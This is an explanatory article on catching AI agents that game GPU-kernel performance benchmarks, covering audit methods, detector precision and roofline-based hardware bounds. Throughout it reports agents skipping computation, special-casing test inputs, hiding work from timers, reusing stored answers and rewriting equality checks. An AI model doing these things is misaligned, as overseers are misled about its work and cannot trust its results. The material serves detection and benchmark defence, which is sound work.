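# Plausibility bounds and audits for detecting gamed performance results

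## How performance results are gamed and what traces this leaves

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and reads the results in a loop. People now use such agents to make programs faster. The evidence that an agent has succeeded is a performance result, which is a measured number such as a runtime, a speedup or a score. Agents sometimes get a better number in ways the task-setter did not intend. This is gaming, which much of the literature calls reward hacking.

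Plausibility bounds and audits can catch gaming after a run ends. A plausibility bound is a limit on what a result can believably be, such as the shortest runtime the chip allows. An audit examines the evaluation files, submitted code and transcript left by the run. The transcript contains the agent's messages, commands and tool outputs, along with its written reasoning where available. Most of the measured evidence on these checks comes from code for GPUs, the chips used to train and run neural networks.

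### A typical task

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU and carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. *KernelBench*, from Stanford University's Scaling Intelligence Lab, is a widely used set of 250 kernel tasks. Each task supplies working code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and the goal is to write custom kernels that compute the same thing faster.

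A submission's speedup is the runtime of the baseline, the implementation it has to beat, divided by the submission's own runtime. Suppose the baseline takes 12 milliseconds and the instruction is "make this at least 2× faster". A submission that takes 5 milliseconds has a speedup of 12/5 = 2.4× and meets the target, while one that takes 8 milliseconds has a speedup of 1.5× and misses it. *KernelBench* introduced a similar measure, fast_p, which is the share of kernels that are correct and have a speedup above a chosen threshold p.

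The harness is the code that runs a submission, checks its output and measures its performance. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness with three steps. It first compiles the submission, then runs it and the reference code on the same test inputs and requires every element of the two outputs to agree to within 0.001. (Exact equality would be too strict, since reordering a sum changes its rounding.) If the outputs agree, the harness times the submission, taking the median of 100 runs after 3 warm-up runs.

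Several details of this arrangement make gaming possible. The harness runs the same submission many times, so an answer from an early run may still be available in a later one. The submission often shares a process with the harness and can reach the harness's functions. A GPU also works asynchronously. The main processor puts work into a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for it to finish. A timer that measures only one stream, or that stops before the queue is empty, misses the rest of the work.

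### Four kinds of gaming

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which revises the benchmark, lists four common patterns. In two of them, the model skips the work, either by calling a ready-made library operator instead of writing a kernel or by writing a kernel and never calling it. In another, the submitted kernel does nothing but reuses an answer already computed, because the harness reads the output from memory where the reference implementation has just left the right values. In the last, the computation runs on one stream while the timer measures another, so the recorded time is false. The list omits a further kind of gaming, which is weakening the comparison or the test, but other sources describe many cases of it.

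**Skipping the work.** *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The standard test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so the output was correct, and the reported speedup was 374×.

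Some forms of skipping don't produce an implausible runtime. Tehrani and colleagues found six variants in which the library operator still does the computation and the custom kernel does none of it. In one, the kernel copies a finished result. In another, it adds zeros to the input. In a third, it sits behind a condition that always sends execution to the library instead. These submissions run at roughly the library's own speed, so the evidence is in the code rather than the runtime. Tehrani and colleagues therefore follow every name reachable from the submission's entry point and reject the submission if they find no custom kernel. A kernel that only copies a result passes this test because the program does launch it, so a language model also reads the code.

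Some submissions appear faster because they falsify the timing. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a project that trained a model to write kernels by rewarding speed, the model learned to put its work on streams that the timer did not cover. *CUDA-L1* also describes lazy evaluation, in which the submission returns a placeholder and computes the answer only when the correctness check accesses it, after the timer has stopped. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents observed at NVIDIA replaced the timing function itself.

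The trick also appears outside kernels. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task about speeding up the training of a language model. Mythos Preview found a function that the harness called outside the timed part and moved the computation into it, so the timed call only had to look up the result.

**Reusing an answer.** Lin and colleagues saw agents compute a result once, during the correctness check, store it under the memory address of the input, and copy it out on every timed run. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) showed how much this can inflate a speedup by deliberately loosening their own harness so that inputs stayed fixed. One submission then scored 5309× by storing its result and recognising the input from its address and a few sampled elements. The same code had a speedup of 20× on new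 inputs, so it also contained a good optimization, and it would have been wrong to reject the submission as worthless.

A submission can reuse the reference output without storing anything. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) explains that if a program allocates GPU memory and never fills it, it may receive the block that still holds the reference output.

Some results are gamed by changing the checker, the inputs, the task's parameters or the baseline, which weakens the test or the comparison. The submission itself may do real work or none. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 redefined the equality test so that any output counted as a match. KernelBench's *Evaluation*, a guide for users of the benchmark, mentions submissions that modify the inputs to pass the correctness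 check. *CUDA-L1* reports manipulation of parameters, such as the batch size, that help determine how much work the task requires.

A subtler way to game a result is to slow down the baseline. Its runtime depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. PyTorch controls part of this through a global setting, which a submission can change. The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* guards against this by recording the numerical settings and restoring the required ones before it times the baseline.

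The table sets each kind against the places where an auditor might look. "Held-out inputs" are test inputs that the agent never saw.

| Kind of gaming | Number | Files | Transcript | Submitted code | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the work | Huge speedup if the computation is gone; ordinary if a library does it | Usually nothing | A plan to exploit the test inputs, if the agent wrote one down | Special case for the test's inputs; kernel that nothing calls | Wrong output on held-out inputs, if the computation is gone |
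| Falsifying the clock | Runtime often near zero | Edited timing code, if the change is on disk | Commands that probe or alter the timer | Extra streams or threads; deferred results; replaced timing functions | Runtime rises once the harness waits for all the work |
| Reusing an answer | Runtime often near zero | Usually nothing | A search for the reference output | Results stored by memory address; output memory that nothing fills | Slower or wrong on held-out inputs |
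| Weakening the comparison or the test | Anything, including a modest gain | Edited checker, inputs or settings | Edits to the same files | Replaced comparison function; changed global settings | Gain shrinks, or the output fails, under the original harness |

No single column is enough. The files column has fewer entries than one might expect, because a submission can replace a function inside the running program without changing any file on disk. What the transcript reveals depends on how much the agent writes. A rerun on held-out inputs is good at catching stored answers and missing computation, but it will pass a submission that makes an undisclosed call to the library, because the output is correct and the runtime is real.

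### Audits, flags and honest errors

Prevention means changing the task or the harness before the run so that a trick fails. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* keeps the reference output in memory until the correctness check is over, so that the submission cannot be allocated that memory. Lin and colleagues shift every memory address by 256 bytes on each timed run, so that a submission cannot use an address to look up a stored answer. *CANN Bench* (2026), a kernel benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, includes such defences in its specification instead of relying on a later review of the leaderboard.

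Audits remain necessary because prevention covers only the tricks its designers thought of. Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits appear after it patches the known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect. It recommends that people inspect any high-scoring output even with all the automated checks in place. But audits make mistakes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) contrasts them with tasks that contain a deliberate, detectable opportunity to cheat, where a program can verify exactly whether the agent took it. This method detects only the cheat it was built for.

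The output of an automatic check is best treated as a flag that a result needs examination, not as a verdict. Budanaz and colleagues used such flags to select 54 of 10,633 graded submissions (about 0.5%) for manual inspection. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the source code of 453 kernels that still beat the baseline after stricter testing. Both models flagged the same six. Manual review confirmed four as gaming and cleared the other two, whose loops merely had the size of the test's arrays hard-coded, a standard practice in GPU programming.

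*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, has an unusually clear rule for what counts as an exploit attempt. The agent must have executed the action, and the commands themselves must show its purpose, as when they edit the program that collects the measurements. Stated reasoning can support a finding but isn't required, because the amount of visible reasoning varies so much between models. Failed attempts also count. Language models read every trial, and people then checked each counted finding by hand. Eleven borderline cases, such as an agent that ran its development measurements through an edited copy of a checker, went on a separate list.

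Measurement error is the most common innocent explanation for a strange number. The same code on the same machine takes a different time on each run, because the operating system, the processor's caches and background programs all interfere. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks. The benchmarks provided a standard solution and a supposedly faster one for each task, and the researchers ran both 30 times. Only 94 of the supposedly faster solutions, or 6.11%, were significantly faster. One of the others had only reordered some conditional statements. However, when the researchers read 308 of the pairs that showed no significant difference, they found that 209 contained a plausible improvement that the test inputs failed to bring out.

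Changing machines adds more uncertainty. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed the reference solutions of three benchmarks on different machines, and in each benchmark some solutions ran slower than the programs they were meant to improve.

A poor choice of baseline inflates results more systematically. KernelBench's usual baseline does its arithmetic in FP32, a 32-bit format, but recent NVIDIA chips can multiply matrices much faster in TF32, which keeps fewer bits of each number. On the benchmark's 100 or so tasks that chain several operations together, GPT-5.5 had an average speedup of 1.67× against the FP32 baseline. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the baseline, from FP32 to TF32, the average fell to 0.88×, slower than PyTorch. Hidden tests, which screen out shortcuts such as the ReLU one, lowered the average only slightly further,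 to 0.85×. The same inflation would have been gaming if a submission had itself forced the baseline into the slower format.

Very short tasks also distort results, because the fixed overhead of launching a kernel outweighs the computation time. For this reason, Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged its ReLU task, which raised the runtime from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, does not count ordinary errors and unfinished work as reward hacking unless the agent uses them to influence the evaluation. Most auditors would make the same distinction, but it can be hard to apply. Lin and colleagues describe a submission that recorded its GPU work once and replayed the recording in the timing loop. The recording pass filled the output with correct values, but the replays contained no work because the kernel had been launched on the wrong stream. They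 class this as an exploit, though a human programmer could make the same mistake in good faith and get an identical runtime. The speedup is false in either case, so an auditor can reject the number without determining intent.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Three measures describe how well a check separates gamed runs from honest ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs are gamed and 80 are honest, and that a check flags 24 runs, of which 16 are gamed and 8 are honest.

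- Recall is the share of gamed runs that the check flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that were gamed: 16 of 24, or 67%.

A check's precision depends heavily on how common gaming is. The audit in *Occamy-1.0* confirmed gaming in 4 of 4,352 runs. At that frequency, a check with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag about 435 honest runs along with 3 gamed ones, so its precision would be below 1%. On one METR task, by contrast, o3 eventually gamed every run, so any flag would be correct.

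Authors do not always distinguish between false-positive rate, precision and recall. When METR writes that its detection methods have a "very high false-positive rate", it probably means that their precision is low, with many of the flagged runs turning out to be honest. Recall is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires counting the gamed runs that no check flagged.

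## Calculating the fastest runtime the hardware allows

One check needs only the reported runtime, a description of the task and the chip's data sheet. A GPU has a maximum number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second and a maximum number of bytes it can move per second between its main memory and its arithmetic units. A task that requires a known number of operations and bytes therefore has a shortest possible runtime on a given chip, called the hardware bound. NVIDIA's kernel developers call it the speed of light, or SOL, and the abbreviation appears in the names of several benchmarks and tools.

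### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, introduced the model behind this calculation. They wanted to show programmers which part of a computer was holding a program back. The model describes a program by its operational intensity, which is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. Two limits then apply to its speed:

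attainable rate = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operational intensity)

One of their examples is an AMD computer that could perform 17.6 billion operations and move 15 billion bytes per second. At an intensity of 1 operation per byte, memory can supply data for only 15 billion operations per second. The program is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units would not speed it up. At an intensity of 2, memory could support 30 billion operations per second, but the processor can perform only 17.6 billion, so the program is compute-bound. On a graph of attainable rate against intensity, the limit is shaped like a roof, rising until it reaches 17.6 billion operations per second and then staying flat.

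An auditor usually has a runtime instead of a rate. Runtime is operations divided by rate, and intensity is operations divided by bytes, so the same formula becomes:

hardware bound = max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The first term is the time the arithmetic would take if data transfers were instant. The second is the time the transfers would take if arithmetic were instant. The bound is the larger of the two rather than their sum because a chip can calculate and move data at the same time. Real programs rarely overlap the two perfectly, but the bound must allow for perfect overlap, or a very good legitimate kernel could beat it. For the same reason, the byte count includes each input and output only once, even though many programs read the same data repeatedly.

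### A matrix multiplication on an H100

Scaling Intelligence Lab gives KernelBench users a worked example of multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices in BF16, a 16-bit number format, on an NVIDIA H100.

Each element of the result is a sum of 4096 products, which takes 4096 multiplications and about as many additions. There are 4096² elements, so the total is 2 × 4096³, or about 137.4 billion operations. The H100's peak rate for BF16 matrix arithmetic is about 990 trillion operations per second:

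137.4 billion ÷ 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.139 ms

The chip must also read two matrices and write one. At 2 bytes per element, that is 3 × 4096² × 2, or about 100.7 million bytes. The H100's memory bandwidth is about 3.35 trillion bytes per second:

100.7 million ÷ 3.35 trillion per second ≈ 0.030 ms

The hardware bound is therefore 0.139 ms. The task is compute-bound because it performs about 1,365 operations per byte, well above the roughly 296 at which an H100 working in BF16 becomes compute-bound. If a submission reports 0.1 ms for this multiplication, the submission, the measurement or the calculation is wrong.

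The Scaling Intelligence Lab calls the estimate very conservative. It assumes that the arithmetic units are never idle, that launching the kernel is instant, and that only transfers to and from main memory take time. Well-optimized kernels normally take longer, so the lab suggests that a runtime exactly at the bound may also deserve a closer look.

The peak rate must match the number format in use, since a chip can do far more 16-bit operations per second than 32-bit ones. The detector in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses the bound for FP16, a 16-bit format.

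### The largest speedup anyone could achieve

Published results often give a speedup without the runtimes behind it. Even so, a submission's runtime can't be shorter than the hardware bound, which puts a ceiling on the speedup:

largest possible speedup = baseline runtime ÷ hardware bound

The maximum speedup is the baseline's runtime divided by the hardware bound. If the baseline for the matrix multiplication took 0.2 ms, no kernel could be more than 0.2/0.139 ≈ 1.44 times as fast. A large reported speedup therefore implies that the baseline was much slower than the hardware allows, and an auditor can check whether that is believable.

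Consider the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged and earned a reported speedup of 374×. Zhang and colleagues ran it on an H200, which has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second. The input was a 4096×393,216 array in FP32, at 4 bytes per element. That is 1.61 billion elements, or 6.44 billion bytes. An honest ReLU kernel has to read all of them and write as many again:

12.9 billion bytes ÷ 4.8 trillion per second ≈ 2.7 ms

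ReLU needs about one comparison per element, which would take only 0.16 ms even at 10 trillion operations per second, a rate well below the chip's peak. The task is therefore memory-bound, with a hardware bound of about 2.7 ms.

For the kernel's 374-fold speedup to be real, the baseline would have had to take at least 374 × 2.7 ms, or about one second. It would then have moved about 12.8 billion bytes per second, or 0.27% of the H200's bandwidth. PyTorch's ReLU goes through the array only once, so it could not plausibly waste more than 99% of the bandwidth.

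Scaling Intelligence Lab's enlarged ReLU task took 6.97 ms on an H100. If the array was the same size and the H200 is no slower, the 2.7 ms minimum runtime limits the speedup over that baseline to about 6.97/2.7 ≈ 2.6×. A 374× speedup would mean a runtime of 0.019 ms. To read and write the whole array in that time, the chip would need about 144 times its actual bandwidth. A runtime that short was possible only because the kernel did not move the data at all.

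Other tasks allow much larger speedups. KernelBench's version of GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, makes PyTorch run seven separate kernels, each of which reads from and writes to main memory. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that did all seven steps in one pass. Zhang and colleagues measured a speedup of 8.5× and judged it genuine. The baseline moves roughly seven times as much data as necessary, so a speedup of about 7× would be possible even if each baseline step ran at full bandwidth. An 8.5× speedup would have been impossible on the ReLU task against a 6.97 ms baseline.

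### Deriving the bound automatically

Counting operations and bytes by hand is easy for one multiplication, but SOL-ExecBench, NVIDIA's kernel benchmark, needs several thousand bounds because it has 235 problems with around 16 input sizes each. Many of the problems also chain several operations together. Lin and colleagues derive the bounds with a tool called SOLAR, which starts from the PyTorch code and works in three stages.

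SOLAR first runs the program and records a graph of its operators, including the shape of every array that passes between them. It then rewrites each operator as an einsum, a notation that spells out which indices the operator multiplies and sums over. Matrix multiplication, for instance, becomes

C[m,n] = Σₖ A[m,k] × B[k,n]

Operation counts and array sizes follow directly from the notation. If the indices m, n and k take M, N and K values, there are M × N × K multiplications and about as many additions, and the three arrays have MK, KN and MN elements. SOLAR keeps a table of conversions for operators it has already processed. For a new operator, a language model writes a conversion, and SOLAR checks it by comparing the einsum's output with the original operator's. In the last stage, SOLAR adds up the operations and bytes and applies the roofline formula, using the chip's peak rates at the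 clock speed of the test. The harness fixes that speed at 1,500 MHz for NVIDIA's B200.

The byte total includes only what the program as a whole must read and write. It leaves out intermediate results, because a kernel that fuses several operations can keep those on the chip, as the GELU kernel did. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, from the language model Jamba. The fused version moves about 126 million bytes, which takes roughly 0.016 ms at the B200's 8 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, so it sets the bound, which is 0.06 ms.

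*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a later version, uses the language model for more of the work but checks its output in the same way. The model translates an entire PyTorch or JAX program (JAX is another library for neural networks) into simple loops, and the tool runs them and compares their output with the original program's. Conventional code then builds the einsum graph and calculates the bounds, so the language model can't introduce arithmetic mistakes at that point. According to the paper, this covers every KernelBench task, while existing operation counters cover 75–84% of them and ignore memory traffic.

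The newer tool produces unfused, fused and cache-aware bounds, and an auditor has to choose which to use as the threshold. The unfused bound assumes that a program writes every intermediate result to main memory and reads it back. That is a fair limit for a program that runs its operators one at a time, but an honest fused kernel can beat it. An auditor who used it would therefore flag the optimization that most of these tasks are meant to encourage.

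### Allowing for limited on-chip memory

Huang, Damani and colleagues report that they observed no violations of SOLAR's bounds. This suggests that false positives are rare, but a bound of zero would never be violated either. A bound also has to be reasonably close to what a real kernel can achieve, because gamed runtimes above it go undetected.

Assuming that each input is read from main memory only once can make the bound much too low. *Mind the Gap* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) reports that an NVIDIA A100 multiplying two roughly 4000×4000 matrices moved 6.5 times as many bytes to and from main memory as this assumption implies. Some of the excess came from how the program arranged its work, and some from the chip's limited on-chip memory, which no programmer can change. The paper's method, Orojenesis, calculates the unavoidable traffic for a given amount of on-chip memory.

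The H100 example shows why on-chip storage matters. If the chip could hold only about 33,000 bytes, it might compute the result one 128×128 tile at a time, keeping each tile on the chip while streaming in the rows and columns that contribute to it. The result has 32 tiles along each side, so each input matrix would have to cross from main memory 32 times. Total traffic would rise from 0.1 billion bytes to about 2.2 billion, which would take 0.65 ms to move. The multiplication would then be memory-bound, and a bound of 0.139 ms would be less than a quarter of the fastest runtime this arrangement could achieve.

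Orojenesis models an imaginary machine with one buffer and one large main memory, and goes through every way of dividing the calculation into tiles. For each, it records the buffer space needed and the bytes moved. The lowest traffic found at each buffer size forms a curve, and because the search is exhaustive, no way of dividing the calculation can do better. The curve is also a valid limit for real chips, because their multiple levels of storage and many parallel processors can add traffic but can't reduce it below the curve.

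The correction makes no difference in the H100 example. *Mind the Gap* finds that a matrix multiplication can reach the minimum traffic once the buffer is slightly larger than the smallest matrix. Here that is about 34 million bytes, which fits in the H100's 50-million-byte cache. The task is compute-bound in any case. The correction is more useful for memory-bound tasks whose data is too large for the cache, where the simple calculation may give a minimum runtime several times shorter than any kernel could achieve.

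### Scoring results against the bound

SOL-ExecBench also uses the hardware bound to grade submissions. If b is the baseline's runtime, h the hardware bound and t the submission's runtime, then

SOL score = (b − h) / ((t − h) + (b − h))

A submission that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. Slower submissions approach 0. Lin and colleagues illustrate the formula with a baseline of 100 and a bound of 50, which give these results:

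| Submission's runtime | Speedup | SOL score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.67× | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1× | 0.50 |
| 75 | 1.33× | 0.67 |
| 50 | 2× | 1.00 |
| 40 | 2.5× | 1.25 |

The last row follows from 50 / (−10 + 50) = 1.25, which is outside the intended range of 0 to 1. Its 2.5× speedup would attract little attention on a leaderboard, but it is impossible on this task if the bound is correct. When a score falls outside the range in this way, Lin and colleagues inspect the submission for gaming and review SOLAR's bound, which may be wrong. They do the same if the baseline is faster than the bound.

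The size of a speedup is a poor guide to how close a kernel is to the bound. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between speedup over PyTorch and distance from the bound for their agent's solutions (r = 0.10, with both on logarithmic scales). Some kernels were 10 times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than 10 times as long as the bound. Few scores came close to 1, and the median was 0.732 with PyTorch as the baseline, which means that a typical solution had closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the bound.

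### The same calculation on other chips

Huawei's *CANN Bench* calculates a similar limit for its Ascend 910B2 chip. Its designers prefer a hardware limit to a software baseline because the baseline changes whenever someone improves the software. An unchanged kernel may be 2× as fast as this quarter's library but only 1.4× as fast as next quarter's.

The roofline model has two limits, arithmetic and memory bandwidth, while the Ascend calculation has six, one for each kind of unit on the chip that can work at the same time: one for matrix arithmetic, one for other arithmetic and four for moving data. For a given way of organizing the work, the slowest of the six determines the runtime. The final limit is the shortest runtime allowed by any of the tile shapes, schedules and numbers of active cores considered. Data movement sets the limit in 63% of the benchmark's 1,060 test cases and matrix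 arithmetic in only 11%, so an auditor who counted only operations would get most of these limits wrong.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) also gives each of its problems a roofline limit. It keeps track of versions of these limits.

*CANN Bench* uses the same scoring formula as SOL-ExecBench. It leaves scores above 1 uncapped and flags them for review, on the reasoning that the score keeps growing as a runtime falls further below the bound. However, the score grows only until the denominator reaches zero, and below that runtime it is negative. With a baseline of 80 and a bound of 50, a runtime of 40 scores 30 / (−10 + 30) = 1.5, a runtime of 20 makes the denominator zero, and a runtime of 10 scores 30 / (−40 + 30) = −3. Negative scores can occur whenever the baseline is less than twice the bound, and a filter that looks for scores above 1 will miss them. A harness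 should therefore compare the runtime with the bound before it calculates a score.

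## What it proves when a result beats the hardware bound

It is tempting to treat a runtime below the hardware bound as proof of cheating. It proves something weaker, because the bound depends on four premises:

1. Every correct solution must do the work that the auditor counted.
2. The chip's real peak rates are no higher than the assumed ones.
3. The data must travel to and from main memory during the measurement.
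4. The clock covers the whole job.

If all four premises are true, no runtime can be below the bound. A runtime below it therefore shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Gaming can make a premise false: the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged skipped the counted work, and a submission that replaces the timing function keeps the measured time from covering the whole job. But each premise can also be false when the agent has done nothing wrong.

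### When a correct solution needs less work

One way to multiply two large matrices is to split each into four blocks and treat the blocks as if they were single numbers. This normally takes 8 block multiplications and 4 block additions. Strassen's method, which Ballard, Demmel and colleagues (2012), in *Communication-Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Strassen's Matrix Multiplication*, adapt to supercomputers, needs only 7 multiplications but 18 additions. The top-left block of the result, for example, is normally A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁. Strassen's method builds it from four products:

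(A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂) + A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁) − (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂ + (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

If you multiply this out, everything cancels except A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁. This block takes four products, but the method reuses products across blocks, so seven are enough for all four blocks.

For the 4096×4096 multiplication in BF16 on an H100, the ordinary count of operations gives a bound of 0.139 ms. With seven-eighths of the multiplications, the arithmetic could take as little as 0.121 ms, 12.5% below the bound. Applying the method again inside each block reduces 64 small multiplications to 49 and lowers the minimum to 0.106 ms.

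The extra additions make this hard to achieve. They require little arithmetic but move a lot of data. If each of the 18 additions read two blocks from main memory and wrote one back, they would move about 453 million bytes, which would take 0.135 ms. Eliminating the multiplication saves only 0.017 ms. A fast implementation has to combine the additions with the multiplications to avoid most of this traffic.

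Programmers have used Strassen's method to outperform standard libraries. On NVIDIA's V100, Huang, Yu and van de Geijn got speedups of up to 1.11× over NVIDIA's own library with one level of the method and 1.19× with two (*Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs*, 2018). The multiplication counts alone would allow 1.14× and 1.31×. Zhu, Cao and colleagues used Strassen's method and its relatives to beat standard libraries by 7.59–17.85% on several GPUs and CPUs (*FalconGEMM*, 2026). Most of their results exceeded the speed that the chip's peak rate allows for ordinary multiplication. An auditor who sees such a result can check whether the code performs seven block multiplications and, if so, recalculate the bound with the smaller count.

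A kernel that legitimately beats the bound this way can still be a poor replacement for the original. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran two levels of Strassen's method in a language model, rounding the block sums to FP8, an 8-bit format. The model's accuracy on 240 multiple-choice questions fell from 34.58% to 18.75%. Two repaired versions had roughly the original accuracy, but their answers changed on 5.83% and 10.00% of the questions when the researchers altered only later text that should have had no influence. Strassen's method adds together rows that belong to different words, and after rounding, the unwanted terms no longer cancel exactly. Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by doing the sums on integers, which don't need rounding, and their kernels are still faster than ordinary 8-bit integer multiplication on an NVIDIA H20.

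Strassen's method saves an eighth of the multiplications, but some benchmark tasks accidentally permit a solution that skips all of them. KernelBench's Level 2 Problem 80 consists of a matrix multiplication, then the maximum of each row, then the subtraction of the row's mean, then GELU. Taking the maximum leaves a single number in each row, which is its own mean, so the subtraction gives zero, and GELU of zero is zero. A kernel that fills the output with zeros without reading its input is therefore correct for every possible input.

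GPT-5.5 used this to reach a reported speedup of 34× on Problem 80, cutting the time from 0.386 ms to about 0.011 ms. Zhang and colleagues found two more problems of this kind, 23 and 83, where GPT-5.5's reported speedups were 71× and 235×. Problem 83, for instance, replaces every positive number with zero and then every negative number with zero. Tests on hidden inputs can't catch these kernels because zero is always the right answer.

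The fault here is in the task. A bound that includes the matrix multiplication counts work that no correct solution needs. Zhang and colleagues removed all three problems because writing zeros, though arguably a valid optimization, doesn't show whether an agent can write a fast multiplication. They found these problems by running each of the 250 reference programs with three random seeds under four kinds of input and looking for outputs that never changed. Testing with the standard inputs alone wrongly flagged some programs, mostly deep networks whose outputs barely vary. An auditor can run this check before giving an agent the task.

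Problems 18, 42 and 44 are less clear-cut. Algebra removes redundant steps and the best kernels are more than 10 times as fast as PyTorch, but the output still depends on the input. Zhang and colleagues kept these problems and treated the simplification as legitimate. A bound for the original steps may be too high for such a task, and an automatic tool won't necessarily correct it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that SOLAR uses only the shapes of arrays, so it can miss savings that depend on the arrays' values.

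### When the chip is faster than the auditor assumed

A chip has a different peak rate for each number format. In an appendix, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, by Hari, Balaji and colleagues at NVIDIA, works through the 4096×4096 multiplication again with FP32 matrices and the H100's clock locked at 1,500 MHz instead of its maximum of 1,980 MHz, which lowers the arithmetic peaks in proportion. The appendix covers TF32 and FP16. The FP32 row below uses the H100's peak of about 67 trillion operations per second for ordinary FP32 arithmetic.

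| Format used for the arithmetic | Peak at 1,980 MHz (trillion operations per second) | Peak at 1,500 MHz | Hardware bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | 51 | 2.7 ms |
| TF32 | 494.7 | 374.8 | 0.367 ms |
| FP16 | 989.4 | 749.6 | 0.183 ms |

The matrices stay in FP32 in main memory in all three cases. Moving them takes at least 0.060 ms, so the arithmetic sets the bound.

Suppose a kernel reads the FP32 matrices, converts the numbers to FP16 on the chip and takes 0.25 ms. It runs almost 11 times as fast as the FP32 bound allows, and its time is 32% below the TF32 bound. Yet it performs every multiplication and reaches only 73% of the FP16 peak.

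Whether this counts as gaming depends on the rules of the task. Hari and colleagues let their agents use smaller formats as long as the inputs and outputs remained in FP32. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, 259 of them for the most common exploit, which was computing in FP16 and converting the answer back to FP32. They do permit smaller formats on problems that don't need all 32 bits, provided the output passes a tight error tolerance. An auditor therefore has to calculate the bound from the fastest format that the task permits. On an H100 that might be FP8, which has about twice the peak of FP16 and would give a bound of 0.092 ms.

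Misreading the data sheet can also change the bound by a factor of two. NVIDIA advertises TF32 at 989 trillion operations per second, but that figure applies only to matrices with a particular pattern of zeros, so using it for ordinary matrices would halve the bound. The bound also depends on clock speed. If an auditor calculates the FP16 bound for 1,500 MHz but the chip runs at 1,980 MHz, a legitimate kernel could take 0.16 ms and appear to beat the bound by almost 13%. Locking the clock, or at least recording its actual speed, prevents this.

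A limit on memory bandwidth is harder to set because chips rarely reach the advertised figure. A small test program can measure the bandwidth, but the result is the speed of that program, not a limit on the chip. *TileMaxSim* (2026) reports a kernel on an H100 that moved 3,147 billion bytes per second, which is more than the test program meant to find the chip's achievable maximum had moved. The kernel was still about 6% below the advertised 3,350 billion.

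The gap between advertised and measured bandwidth can be much wider. On the graphics card in *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026), the advertised bandwidth was 456 billion bytes per second and the measured one about 270 billion. Using the measured figure would make the minimum time for a memory-bound task 69% longer. Any kernel that used the memory better than the test program would then look impossible, so the advertised peak is the safer choice for detecting impossible results. The choice also affects whether compute or memory sets the bound. In that study, 55% of the matrix multiplications were compute-bound by the advertised figure, but only 32% by the measured one.

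### When the data is already on the chip

The bound for a memory-bound task assumes that every input comes from main memory. A harness that runs the same submission many times can break this assumption without any help from the agent.

An operation that reads 16 million bytes and writes 16 million would take about 0.0096 ms at the H100's full memory bandwidth. But the chip has a 50-million-byte cache, and after a warm-up run both arrays may still be in it. If the cache delivered data twice as fast as main memory, a kernel that processes every element could finish in 0.0048 ms, half the bound, not counting launch time. The 4096×4096 multiplication couldn't beat its bound this way, because faster data transfers wouldn't shorten its arithmetic time.

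Lin and colleagues clear the cache by overwriting a 256 MB block of GPU memory before each timed run. Zhang and colleagues instead use three warm-up runs, partly to fill the caches. This is a reasonable way to get stable timings, but a kernel with small arrays could then legitimately beat a main-memory bound. Larger tasks, such as the enlarged ReLU task from Scaling Intelligence Lab, avoid this problem because arrays of several billion bytes can't fit in a cache.

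Repeated inputs also make gaming possible. In early runs on one type of kernel, the agents in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reported speedups above 1000×, which the project traced to a harness that reused its inputs. The size of the speedup suggests that the kernels were returning stored answers, since these can remove nearly all the work, while cached inputs can speed up a kernel by at most the ratio of cache bandwidth to main memory bandwidth.

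### When the clock misses part of the job

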